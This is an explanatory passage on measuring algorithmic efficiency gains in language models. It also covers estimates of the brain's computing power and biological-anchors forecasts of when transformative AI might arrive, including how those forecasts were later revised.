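More recent changes can be smaller still. Rotary encoding represents the distance between tokens by rotating pairs of numbers at fixed rates. In *LeRoPE*, Karypis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) instead let the model learn the 32 rates during training. Across models with 52 million to 2.5 billion parameters, the old method needed about 7% more compute to match the new one at the smallest size and 3.4% more at the largest. They trained each of the largest models only once, although repeated runs at 217 million parameters all favoured the new method. Even if gains of 3.4% compounded perfectly, doubling efficiency would take 21 of them. The decline from 7% to 3.4% also shows that tests on a small model can overestimate a change's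 benefit in a large one.

### Changes that save more at larger scale

Other changes become more valuable as compute grows. Gundlach and colleagues trained modern transformers, 2017-style transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes, the largest with 29 million parameters. For each type, they took 1.9 as the loss floor and fitted the rest:

loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

C is the training compute, and a larger α means the loss falls faster as compute grows. The fitted α was 0.093 for modern transformers, 0.089 for the 2017-style ones and 0.067 for LSTMs. The switch from LSTMs to transformers therefore greatly increased how quickly the loss falls with compute, and the changes to transformers since 2017 added little. On the fitted curves, an LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, but 29 times as much to reach 4.4.

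The exponents determine how fast this gap widens. To match a transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39. The transformer's gain is the ratio of the two amounts of compute, which grows as C^0.39, so ten times the compute makes the gain almost 2.5 times as large.

The second scale-dependent change was a correction to how developers divide compute between model size and data. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended putting most of any increase in compute (C) into a larger model, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and training tokens as C^0.27. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained the Chinchilla model, found that the two should grow at about the same rate. Later researchers traced the earlier error to the use of small models, an incomplete count of parameters and a fixed warm-up period at the start of training.

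Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from this correction without training any models. They assumed that the Chinchilla scaling law is right and worked out how much compute a developer would waste by following Kaplan's rule. Their formula gives a gain of about 1.2 times at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.4 times at 10²² and 18 times at 10²⁴. The actual gain depends on whether developers followed Kaplan's rule, which is unclear for many models.

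The researchers then estimated the total gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they use as a typical budget for a notable model in 2023:

| Source of the gain | Factor | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers sized by Kaplan's rule | 352 | 72% |
| Chinchilla balance of model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| All other changes included | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

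The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the reconstructed gain. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain might be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement that hardware makes in ten years if it doubles every two years. By this account, new methods have helped developers with large budgets far more than those with small budgets. Researchers with small budgets may also overlook the most important ideas, because the benefits look modest at the scales they can test.

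The experiments used far less compute than the models they are meant to explain. The largest used on the order of 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the estimate for 2023 extrapolates the curves by about five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues tested how much this matters by changing the difference between the transformer and LSTM exponents by 25% in either direction while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP. The total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they kept the coefficient A fixed instead, it ranged from 17 to about 2 million. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain in every case, so that finding is much more robust than the estimate of the total.

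Extrapolating the fitted curves only to 2017 levels of compute puts the gain from transformers at a factor of about 77, which agrees reasonably well with other work. Ho and colleagues had estimated 60 from published models, and Sanderson and colleagues 20 to 50 at about 10¹⁹ FLOP. The LSTMs may not have performed as well as they could have. Few researchers have studied how to scale them, and better settings might narrow the gap. On the other hand, sequences of 128 tokens give transformers little chance to benefit from their ability to use distant text.

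The total of 3,360 is also 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain estimated from published models. Better data and better tokenisers (the programs that split text into tokens) could account for most of that gap. Gundlach and colleagues left them out as too uncertain, but estimates in other papers suggest factors of up to 3 for data and 1.68 for tokenisers. The possible error in the extrapolation is much larger than a factor of 6.5, so the gap may not need any explanation.

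### Apparent progress without a new algorithm

A gain that grows with compute can look like a steady stream of inventions. Anson Ho quotes figures from an earlier version of the LSTM experiments, in which the transformer's gain rose from 6.3 at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶. The gain grew about 4.1-fold while compute grew 30-fold, so

exponent = ln(26/6.3) / ln(30) ≈ 0.42

Suppose nobody improves the transformer, but developers increase their compute 4.1-fold each year, the historical rate for notable models. The transformer's efficiency gain over an LSTM then grows by a factor of 4.1^0.42, or about 1.8, every year. After six years the gain is 34 times as large, although the algorithm has not changed. In the latest version of their paper, Gundlach and colleagues estimate this apparent growth at 63% a year.

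Progress over those six years is zero when measured against a transformer of the same design. Gundlach and colleagues use mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their sub-networks, to show how the measured gain depends on the reference. They assume that this design is twice as efficient as a dense transformer, which uses all its parameters for every token, no matter how much compute developers use. The gain over LSTMs then still grows as developers add compute. Researchers who report a growth rate for algorithmic efficiency therefore need to name the reference method.

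Ho and colleagues' formula assumes an equal saving at every size, so it can attribute a widening gap between old and new methods to the passage of time. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, by Steven Byrnes, concludes that the eight-month halving time is mostly an artefact of this assumption. That description is fair if the figure is supposed to show how fast developers are finding new methods. But the saving over an LSTM is real and grows with size. Adding that growth to a forecast whose scaling law already describes transformers would be a mistake.

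Mixture-of-experts models may not be a good example of a constant gain. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, cites one estimate of a 7-fold gain over dense models at 10²² FLOP and another of a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. The estimates differ widely, but both studies found that the gain rises with compute. If so, scale-dependent changes account for more than 88% of the reconstructed progress, and efficiency has been growing even relative to dense transformers.

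Forethought also expects the efficiency gain from training reasoning models to depend on scale. This training reinforces successful attempts, so a model that almost never succeeds has little to learn from. No one has yet measured how the gain varies with compute.

A compute multiplier also depends on how researchers score the models. Diffusion language models start from masked text and can fill in several tokens at once. A widely quoted study found that they need 16 times as much training compute as ordinary language models to reach the same loss. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, repeated the comparison with about 1,700 models. With similar scoring, which averages over random orders of filling in the tokens, they found a multiple of 17.8. When they scored the same trained models in the order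 normally used in practice, it fell to 12.8. For newer designs that generate text in short blocks, it was between 3.0 and 7.8, depending on block length.

### Better data and the compute behind it

Gundlach and colleagues trained every model on the same collection of web text, so their experiments could not measure the contribution of better data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that better data accounts for most of the gain. His main example is Alibaba's Qwen 3, which he says has practically the same architecture and training set-up as Meta's Llama 2 but performs far better. Meta trained Llama 2 mostly on lightly filtered web pages, while Alibaba trained Qwen 3 on a larger dataset that included vast amounts of AI-generated mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions.

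Developers also pay doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions and worked answers. Millidge notes that Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that supply such data, each had revenue of about $1 billion. He presents his argument as a judgement from experience, without detailed evidence. The Qwen comparison does not isolate the effect of data quality, because the newer model was also trained on more data.

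If Millidge is right, the size of the gain depends heavily on the test. Qwen 3's training data suits benchmark questions, but he expects Llama 2 would beat Qwen 3 on obscure forum posts from 2008. Better data can therefore explain fast progress on benchmarks more easily than it can explain the eight-month halving time, which is based on the loss on ordinary text.

Millidge proposed training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran an experiment of this kind. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published training recipe (model design, optimiser and settings) and one public collection of text. They then trained models on different combinations of recipe and text, using 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions.

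At 10¹⁹ FLOP, replacing the 2019 data with the 2025 data gave a 12.0-fold gain, and replacing the recipe gave a 3.7-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two-thirds of the two gains combined. As in the ablation experiments, the gains did not multiply fully. Changing both together gave 1.57 times a year, or about 15-fold over six years, compared with 44-fold if the separate gains had multiplied. Measured in benchmark points, the two effects were nearly independent, and adding them explained 88% of the variation in scores. Some of the shortfall may therefore arise when points are converted into compute.

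The balance could differ in large models. Patel and Han suggest that a small model benefits from careful filtering because it has little capacity for useless material, while a large one can learn from almost anything. Strict filtering would also mean training a large model on the same text many times, which works less well than training it on more text of lower average quality. Forethought cites a study in which the benefit of filtering shrank as compute grew, until using all the data was best.

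Small experiments can also understate the value of better recipes. Patel and Han think that much model research mainly helped by making large runs possible, because it kept training from becoming unstable or running out of memory. A run of 10¹⁹ FLOP has few of these problems. Patel and Han also didn't test AI-generated text or new material from experts, the two kinds of data that Millidge emphasises. Most of their text collections were different selections from the same crawl of the web, and there is a limit to how much developers can improve such a selection.

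Anson Ho gives a reason to think that data matters in large models too. He observed in February 2026 that the best models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Changes that save more compute at larger scale cannot explain that improvement. Better data can, though new training methods for reasoning could too.

Training on text written by AI systems also makes efficiency harder to measure. Suppose a model with 70 billion parameters writes a trillion tokens, and a model with 7 billion parameters trains on them once. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, writing the text takes 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training the smaller model takes 4.2 × 10²² FLOP. A study that counts only the smaller model's training run omits more than three-quarters of the combined compute, as well as the compute used to train the larger model.

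If 100 models of the smaller size train on the same text, each one's share of the compute used to generate it is only about 3% of its training compute. Leaving out the larger model's compute is reasonable when measuring catch-up but misleading when measuring progress at the frontier. Distillation probably doesn't fully explain fast progress, though, since some studies that tried to exclude distilled models still found high rates.

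### The disagreement between Byrnes and Amodei

In February 2026, Byrnes published a breakdown of progress since 2018 that draws on the work of Gundlach and colleagues. Apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, he thinks changes to the core learning method have improved efficiency by a factor of less than about 10, or roughly 30% a year. He allows a factor of 3 for mixture-of-experts models, less than 1.5 for the other small changes in the ablation study and tokenisers together, and 2 for improvements that the study left out. He put the total at 3 to 5 in his first version and raised it after readers commented. He says he is not an expert and has never trained a language model.

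Byrnes divides the remaining progress into four kinds:

- New forms of attention need less memory and let models handle much longer texts. He considers these very important but couldn't put a number on them.
- Engineers make training run faster on particular hardware. They might speed up a hasty first version 20-fold, or threefold once they have already fixed the obvious problems. Such gains have a ceiling, because utilisation cannot exceed 100% and a number cannot take up less than one bit.
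- Better data reduces the training compute needed for a given performance, but he doesn't know by how much. He also thinks that distillation into small models explains most of the fall in the cost of using a model.
- Reasoning, human feedback and the ability to handle images change what models can do, and a factor of saved compute describes these changes poorly.

Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), guesses at a much higher figure, with algorithmic progress now improving efficiency by a factor of about 4 a year. His team's 2020 estimate was 1.68 a year, and he thinks the pace has probably increased considerably since then. He says every leading AI company regularly finds improvements, often worth a factor of about 1.2, sometimes 2 and occasionally 10. He also notes that Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat the original GPT-4 on almost all benchmarks 15 months later, at about a tenth of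 the price. This is equivalent to the price falling by a factor of about 6.3 a year, though prices also reflect hardware costs and profit margins.

An efficiency gain of 4 times a year would compound to about 16,000 times over seven years, which Byrnes finds unbelievable. He thinks Amodei's view implies a gain of at least 3,000 times even if progress was slower at first. That may be unfair to Amodei, whose essay describes a rate that has risen. Growth of 1.68 times a year for four years and then 4 times a year for three would give a total gain of about 510 times.

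Byrnes suspects that Amodei counts some improvements twice. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' peak speed, then buys more chips and finds that communication between them reduces this to 40%. When its engineers restore the 60%, they make training 1.5 times as fast, but outsiders' estimates of compute growth already assume that the new chips run at 60%. Anyone who multiplies that growth by another 1.5 for better algorithms counts the engineers' work twice. The same can happen when engineers adapt training to a new chip that handles numbers stored in fewer bits, because the chip's higher speed is already counted as hardware progress.

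Amodei's figure of 4 may include both efficiency and hardware gains, since he gives it after saying that the 2020 estimate "doesn't take efficiency and hardware into account." If hardware improved by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5 a year, efficiency would account for a factor of about 3. Amodei also has access to improvements that his company has never published, while Byrnes has to rely on public work. Public experiments cannot show how much those unpublished methods improve efficiency.

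### Training GPT-2 again

Outsiders can check the efficiency gains themselves by measuring the cost of reproducing GPT-2. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote nanochat, a small open-source program that trains a model to match GPT-2 on CORE, a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Byrnes quotes Karpathy's cost figures. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 168 hours, which would have cost about $43,000 at the time. By January 2026, nanochat needed about three hours on eight H100s, which cost $73.

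The cost had fallen by a factor of about 600 in seven years, which means it halved every nine months. The newer run used about 220 times fewer chip-hours, and each chip-hour cost $3 instead of $8. This does not separate methods from hardware, because an H100 does far more arithmetic in an hour than a TPU v3. Byrnes suggests a possible split:

| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
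| Better core learning methods | 5 |
| Faster engineering | 2.5 |
| Better data | 8 |
| Total | 600 |

He chose these factors to show that the result is compatible with his breakdown, and did not measure them. For the hardware factor, he assumed that performance per dollar grew by 30% a year. Without that factor, the saving is 100-fold over seven years, or about 1.9 times a year.

Patel and Han's later experiment partly supports the split, since they also found that data mattered more than training recipes. In both cases, though, the choice of test may exaggerate the importance of data. GPT-2 was trained on web pages linked on Reddit, whereas nanochat is trained on web text filtered for educational value. Such text should help more with questions about knowledge and reasoning than with predicting ordinary web pages.

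nanochat's public leaderboard records how quickly people can match GPT-2's score on eight H100s. Between 29 January and 5 February 2026, the best time fell from 3.04 hours to 2.76. The first improvement combined 8-bit arithmetic with a larger model trained on relatively less text, and the second came from raising the batch size to a million tokens. The software company Apidog, in *train your own chatgpt*, reports a later record of 1.65 hours. These records measure time, so they include faster execution as well as savings in compute.

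The leaderboard is modeled on the nanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible. In 2024, participants made the training program 9% faster without changing the learning algorithm by installing a newer version of PyTorch, the software library that runs the calculations.

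## Forecasts based on the computing power of the brain

To predict when machines will be able to do what people do, a forecaster needs both growth rates and an estimate of how much compute would be enough. Forecasters base that estimate on the brain because it is the only system known to do everything people do. They compare brains and computers by total operations per second, including those that run in parallel, because clock speed does not measure how much work a system does in each cycle.

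The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith reviewed estimates of the brain's computing power in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy, a funder interested in when advanced AI might arrive. One of the earliest estimates it covers is from 1958, when John von Neumann assumed 10¹⁰ neurons with about 14 distinct signals per second each, or roughly 10¹¹ bits per second in total. Most later estimates count synapses, which outnumber neurons by a factor of thousands.

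### Moravec's retina and Kurzweil's synapses

The roboticist Hans Moravec started from the retina, the layer of cells at the back of the eye that does the first processing of an image. In his experience with robot vision, detecting an edge or a movement in one patch of an image took about 100 calculations. The retina reports to the brain along about a million nerve fibres, and people can tell apart about ten images per second, so

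10⁶ fibres × 100 calculations × 10 per second = 10⁹ calculations per second

The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the retina. Moravec rounded this to 100,000 and multiplied it by his estimate for the retina, 10⁹ calculations per second, to get 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. In 1998 he predicted that cheap machines would have that much computing power in the 2020s. NVIDIA's V100 reached about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in 2017 and cost around $10,000.

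Both halves of the calculation are open to doubt. Besides detecting edges and movement, the retina does other things, such as anticipating motion and adapting to changes in light. The scaling factor depends on whether one counts neurons or synapses, since the brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina but 100,000 to a million times as many synapses.

In 1999 Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, estimated the brain's computing power by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He expected personal computers to reach this rate around 2020. Matching it that year would have taken about 200 V100 GPUs.

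Kurzweil's figure of 200 is close to a neuron's peak firing rate, but the average rate is far lower. With an average of one spike per second, his method gives 10¹⁴ calculations per second, which one V100 GPU could match.

### Carlsmith's four methods

Carlsmith asks how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any task the brain can, given the right software. He compares this to estimating how many bricks a bridge needs by studying an old bridge. The old bridge may show that 100,000 bricks are enough without showing that 50,000 are too few.

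His main approach, the mechanistic method, estimates the cost of modelling the signals between neurons:

FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per synapse per second × FLOP per spike

- The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses.
- Each receives 0.1 to 1 spikes per second on average. Recordings often show higher rates, but they may favour the most active cells, and spikes take energy. Lennie (2003) calculated that an average of 1.8 per second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes.
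- A spike takes 1 to 100 FLOP to model. At its simplest, it raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving neuron by a fixed amount, which is one addition. The higher figure leaves room for effects such as the way the current through a synapse changes over time, for which one researcher allows 40 FLOP.

The lowest values give 10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³ FLOP/s and the highest give 10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷. Taking the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale gives 10¹⁵.

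A model must also compute when each neuron fires. Simple artificial neurons updated 100 times per second need about 100 FLOP/s each. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which uses differential equations to describe the currents through a neuron's membrane, needs about a million FLOP/s per neuron. For 10¹¹ neurons, the total is again 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith also allows up to 100 FLOP per spike for learning, but he rounds so coarsely that adding the three parts together does not change the range.

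The largest assumption is that modeling a synapse takes no computation between spikes. If a program had to update every synapse each millisecond, it would need 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s even at one FLOP per update. Individual neurons may also be more complicated than these models. One group trained a seven-layer neural network to imitate a detailed simulation of a single cortical neuron, and the network used about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. At that rate, modeling 10¹¹ neurons would take 10²¹ FLOP/s.

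On the other hand, the method can greatly overestimate the computing power of a system that nobody understands. A V100 chip has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and a clock speed of about 10⁹ cycles per second. Someone who budgeted one FLOP per transistor per cycle would estimate its capacity at 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, about 200,000 times the real figure. Carlsmith finds the arguments for a lower number more persuasive than those for a higher one.

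The functional method generalises Moravec's idea. It takes the computing power a machine uses to do the work of one part of the brain and scales it up to the whole brain. Recent neural networks that predict the signals of retinal cells use 10⁷ to 10⁸ FLOP/s per cell, compared with 1,000 in Moravec's estimate, which scales up to 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the brain. Carlsmith gives these figures little weight because the networks may be far larger than the task requires. The result also depends heavily on the chosen task. Eric Drexler started from a Google translation system that used about 10¹¹ FLOP/s, assumed that translation takes 1% of the brain, and got 10¹³ FLOP/s for the whole brain.

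The limit method applies Landauer's principle from physics, under which erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At body temperature this is 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so the brain, running on 20 watts, could erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. An ordinary 8-bit operation takes in two numbers and leaves one, which erases at least eight bits, so a computer with the brain's power supply and temperature could perform at most about 10²¹ such operations per second. This is not a strict bound on the brain, because the brain's processes may not resemble these operations and a computation can in principle avoid erasing almost anything.

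Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed. He warns that neuroscientists have no consensus on the question. His fourth method, which he treats only briefly, estimates the brain's computing power from its communication bandwidth.

### Signals, energy and behaviour

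A large computer spends much of its time moving data, which FLOP/s does not measure. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* (2015) instead uses traversed edges per second (TEPS), a supercomputer benchmark of how fast a machine can follow the connections in a huge random network. If neurons are the points of the network and synapses the connections, each spike arriving at a synapse counts as one traversal. AI Impacts multiplies the brain's 1.8–3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses by 0.1–2 spikes per second and gets 1.8 × 10¹³ to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS.

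Sequoia, the best computer at the time, reached 2.3 × 10¹³ traversed edges per second (TEPS), already within the range estimated for the brain. Matching the brain would have cost $4,700 to $170,000 an hour. AI Impacts guessed that TEPS per dollar grew tenfold every four years, which would bring the cost down to $100 an hour between about 2022 and 2028.

AI Impacts estimates the brain's traversed edges per second (TEPS) by multiplying its number of synapses by the rate at which neurons fire. Carlsmith's mechanistic estimate starts with the same product, so an error in either number would affect both estimates. AI Impacts considers TEPS a relatively independent check on estimates of computation, but only the measurement of computers is independent of Carlsmith's estimate. In the machines AI Impacts compared, TEPS and FLOP/s rose together, and at the ratio between them, a computer able to pass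 as many signals as the brain would have 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

| Estimate | Basis | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec | Retina, scaled up by mass | 10¹⁴ |
| Kurzweil (1999) | Synapses at 200 calculations per second | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Carlsmith, mechanistic | Synapses, average firing rate, FLOP per spike | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Carlsmith, functional | Recent retina models, scaled up | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
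| AI Impacts | TEPS, converted at computers' usual ratio | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Carlsmith, limit | 20 watts and Landauer's principle | At most about 10²¹ |

Energy per operation is useful for estimating running costs, but the brain's figure is as uncertain as its FLOP/s. The brain's 35-fold advantage over an H100 assumes that the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which works out to 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per FLOP. At 10¹³ FLOP/s, the H100 would be about three times as efficient as the brain, and at 10¹⁷ the brain would be 3,500 times as efficient as the H100.

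Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), measure the brain's output and estimate that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits of information per second. An expert typist, for example, enters about ten characters per second, and English text carries about one bit per character because the preceding letters make the next one fairly predictable. This measures how fast a person makes observable choices, and it is a sensible basis for comparing writing speeds.

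A typist produces about 10 bits of behaviour per second, but this rate is a poor measure of the computation behind each choice. If the brain runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, it performs 10¹⁴ FLOP per bit. A language model with 70 billion parameters uses about 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, and a token of four characters carries about four bits, so the model needs roughly 3,000 times fewer FLOP per bit. This does not make the model 3,000 times as efficient, because the typist's brain is also seeing, controlling a body and learning.

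### What matching the brain would leave open

A single H100 already matches Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's computing power, but it may lack other resources the brain has, such as memory. When Eugene Izhikevich simulated a network on the scale of the human brain, he could not store the 10,000 terabytes of synaptic strengths, so his program had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step.

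Software is a larger gap. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Even at a million FLOP/s per neuron, simulating them all would take about 3 × 10⁸ FLOP/s, which an ordinary laptop can supply. Yet when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations.

Developers now create AI systems by training them, which takes far more computation than running them. The image classifier ResNet-152 took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, a billion times the roughly 10¹⁰ it uses to label one picture. Estimates of the brain's FLOP/s cover only the computation needed to run the brain's own algorithm. They exclude training, and a machine could need more or less than that to run, depending on how efficient its algorithm is.

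### From a brain to a training run

Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague, tried to fill the gap on training in her 2020 biological anchors report by estimating when developers could afford to train transformative AI. Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors*, a blog post on her report, describes transformative AI as AI that produces a change as impressive as the Industrial Revolution.

Her anchors are different guesses at the training compute required. The smallest is the computation a person's brain performs while they grow up. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for about 30 years, or 10⁹ seconds, this comes to 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 500 times that. The largest is the computation performed by the brains of every animal in evolutionary history, nearly all of it in nematode worms.

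The anchors in between assume a neural network that runs on about as much compute as the brain and learns by present methods:

training compute = number of examples × seconds per example × FLOP per second

Larger networks need more examples. Cotra calls the seconds per example the horizon, meaning how long the system must act before it gets useful feedback. Suppose, for illustration, that a network running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s needs 10¹⁵ examples. Training it would require 10³⁰ FLOP with a horizon of one second, 3.6 × 10³³ with a horizon of one hour, and about 3 × 10³⁷ with a horizon of one year. Cotra weighted the anchors and combined them into one probability distribution.

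This requirement is for 2020 methods. Cotra let it halve every two to three years as algorithms improved. Developers can train the system in the first year in which

spending × FLOP per dollar ≥ 2020 requirement / algorithmic gain since 2020

She projected spending and hardware prices separately, and her median date fell in the early 2050s.

Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. She started from Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time for image recognition and Paul Christiano's reading of Grace's six domains, which suggested 13 to 36 months. She chose a slower rate because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark, whereas nobody could yet measure progress on training a transformative system. Such a system might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement.

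### The dispute over the anchors

Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that the compute a brain uses does not constrain how much an undiscovered algorithm would need. He pointed out that the brain also runs on about 20 watts, and that nobody would predict that human-level AI would arrive in the year computers could draw 20 watts. He expected researchers to discover a new approach that made the calculation irrelevant, and therefore expected AI sooner than Cotra did.

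Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, replied that the report is better read as a loose bound on when transformative AI will arrive than as an attempt to pinpoint a date. If present methods would work with a given amount of compute, transformative AI should probably arrive by the time that much compute is affordable, and a better method would only bring the date forward. This reading answers the objection about unknown algorithms, but it means the median can no longer be treated as a best guess. It also assumes that present methods can produce such a system, which the brain's FLOP/s cannot show.

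Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, thinks events have supported parts of both positions. Progress has been fairly smooth and has come mostly from more compute, as Cotra assumed. He does not count reasoning models as the kind of new paradigm he thought Yudkowsky was predicting. But Yudkowsky had argued that AI would come early, either because existing methods succeeded quickly or because somebody replaced them, and Alexander credits him with being right to expect it earlier than Cotra did. Transformative AI has not arrived, so Alexander can judge Cotra's inputs and how near it now looks, but her date remains untested.

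### Recomputing the date

Alexander blames the late date mainly on the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. He relies on a 2025 comparison by John Crox, who checked the inputs to Cotra's model and a later one by Tom Davidson against Epoch AI's data. Cotra and Davidson assumed that algorithmic efficiency would grow by about 30% a year and effective compute by a factor of 3.6. In Epoch AI's figures, efficiency grew threefold a year and physical compute 3.6-fold, so effective compute grew by a factor of 10.7.

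A simplified calculation shows how much each correction matters. Alexander estimates that training GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP and that the target is about twelve orders of magnitude higher, or about 10³⁵. At a constant annual growth factor g, reaching it takes 12 / log₁₀ g years. Dividing Cotra's annual growth factor of 3.6 by 1.3 leaves a factor of about 2.8 for physical compute.

| Growth rates used | Growth in effective compute per year | Years from 2020 | Date |
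|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 3.6 | 22 | 2042 |
| Cotra's, with the 16-month halving time unchanged | 4.7 | 18 | 2038 |
| Cotra's, with only physical compute corrected | 4.7 | 18 | 2038 |
| Cotra's, with only algorithms corrected | 8.3 | 13 | 2033 |
| Both corrected | 10.7 | 12 | 2032 |

The faster algorithmic rate alone brings the date forward by almost nine years. On a logarithmic scale, Cotra's decision to slow the 16-month rate explains only about a third of her error. The rest came from the image-recognition figure itself. Alexander suggests that matching AlexNet's accuracy was an easy target for which researchers had already made the obvious improvements, while the hardest tasks left more room for progress.

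The first row gives 2042 instead of the 2050s because the table assumes constant growth, whereas in Cotra's model spending cannot outgrow the economy indefinitely. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, in which AI can also speed up AI research, the median moved from 2043 to 2030.

The threefold rate is uncertain. If physical compute grows 3.6-fold a year, Anson Ho's guess of a tenfold yearly gain would put the date in late 2027. A gain of 12% a year, the low case in his discussion of selection bias, would put it in 2040. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, criticised Cotra's model for using single values instead of ranges for algorithmic efficiency and the fall in hardware prices. Her forecast gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those Alexander now considers typical.

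Alexander also argues that the choice of horizon hardly matters over twelve orders of magnitude, but this seems too strong. In the example above, moving from one second to one year adds 7.5 orders of magnitude, which takes 13 years at Cotra's growth rate and seven at the corrected one. He thinks a horizon of hours to days is the most plausible, partly because METR finds that AI systems already complete tasks that take people hours. But the length of a task differs from the delay before feedback in training. A language model gets feedback on every token it predicts, so it may learn to do long tasks without needing a long horizon in Cotra's sense.

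The estimate of the brain's FLOP/s also affects the forecast date. A tenfold higher estimate implies a larger network, which also needs more training examples. If the number of examples grows in proportion, the training requirement rises a hundredfold, which delays the date by 3.6 years at Cotra's growth rate or about two years at the corrected rate. Moving from Carlsmith's central guess to either end of his range therefore shifts the date by about seven years at Cotra's rate or four at the corrected rate.

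## Combining hardware and algorithmic growth in a forecast

To forecast AI capability, researchers often combine hardware and algorithmic growth into one number, effective compute. It equals physical compute multiplied by the efficiency gain over a fixed earlier method. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁷ FLOP, using methods that need a tenth of the compute that 2024 methods needed for the same result. The run then has an effective compute of 10²⁸ FLOP in 2024 terms.

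Physical compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year. If algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and if it improves tenfold, effective compute grows 50-fold. The table shows how much these rates would reduce loss, using Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of −0.050, and lengthen METR's time horizon, using Whitfill and colleagues' exponent of 0.454.

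| Yearly efficiency gain | Yearly growth in effective compute | Growth over three years | Fall in loss over three years | Time horizon doubles every |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 125 | 21% | 346 days |
| 3 | 15 | 3,400 | 33% | 206 days |
| 10 | 50 | 125,000 | 44% | 142 days |

After three years, the two efficiency rates give amounts of effective compute that differ by a factor of 37, but the falls in loss are much closer. The last column can be roughly checked against past growth in the time horizon. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), an economic model of AI research, uses METR's measurements, in which the time horizon doubled every 196 days over 2019–2025 and every 131 days since 2023. The threefold gain fits the longer trend and the tenfold gain fits the recent one. This is weak support for either, because the exponent comes from only two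 families of models. Whitfill and colleagues also derived their efficiency estimate from the growth in time horizons, so some agreement is to be expected.

### Where the growth in physical compute comes from

The compute of a training run is a product of four factors:

physical compute = value of the chips × peak FLOP/s per dollar × length of the run × utilisation

Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar grows by 49% a year. For fivefold annual growth, the other three factors must together supply growth of about 3.4 times a year. If runs became 20% longer each year and utilisation stayed the same, developers would have to multiply the dollar value of the chips they use by 2.8 each year, or by 22 over three years, so a forecast of fivefold growth depends mostly on how fast spending will grow.

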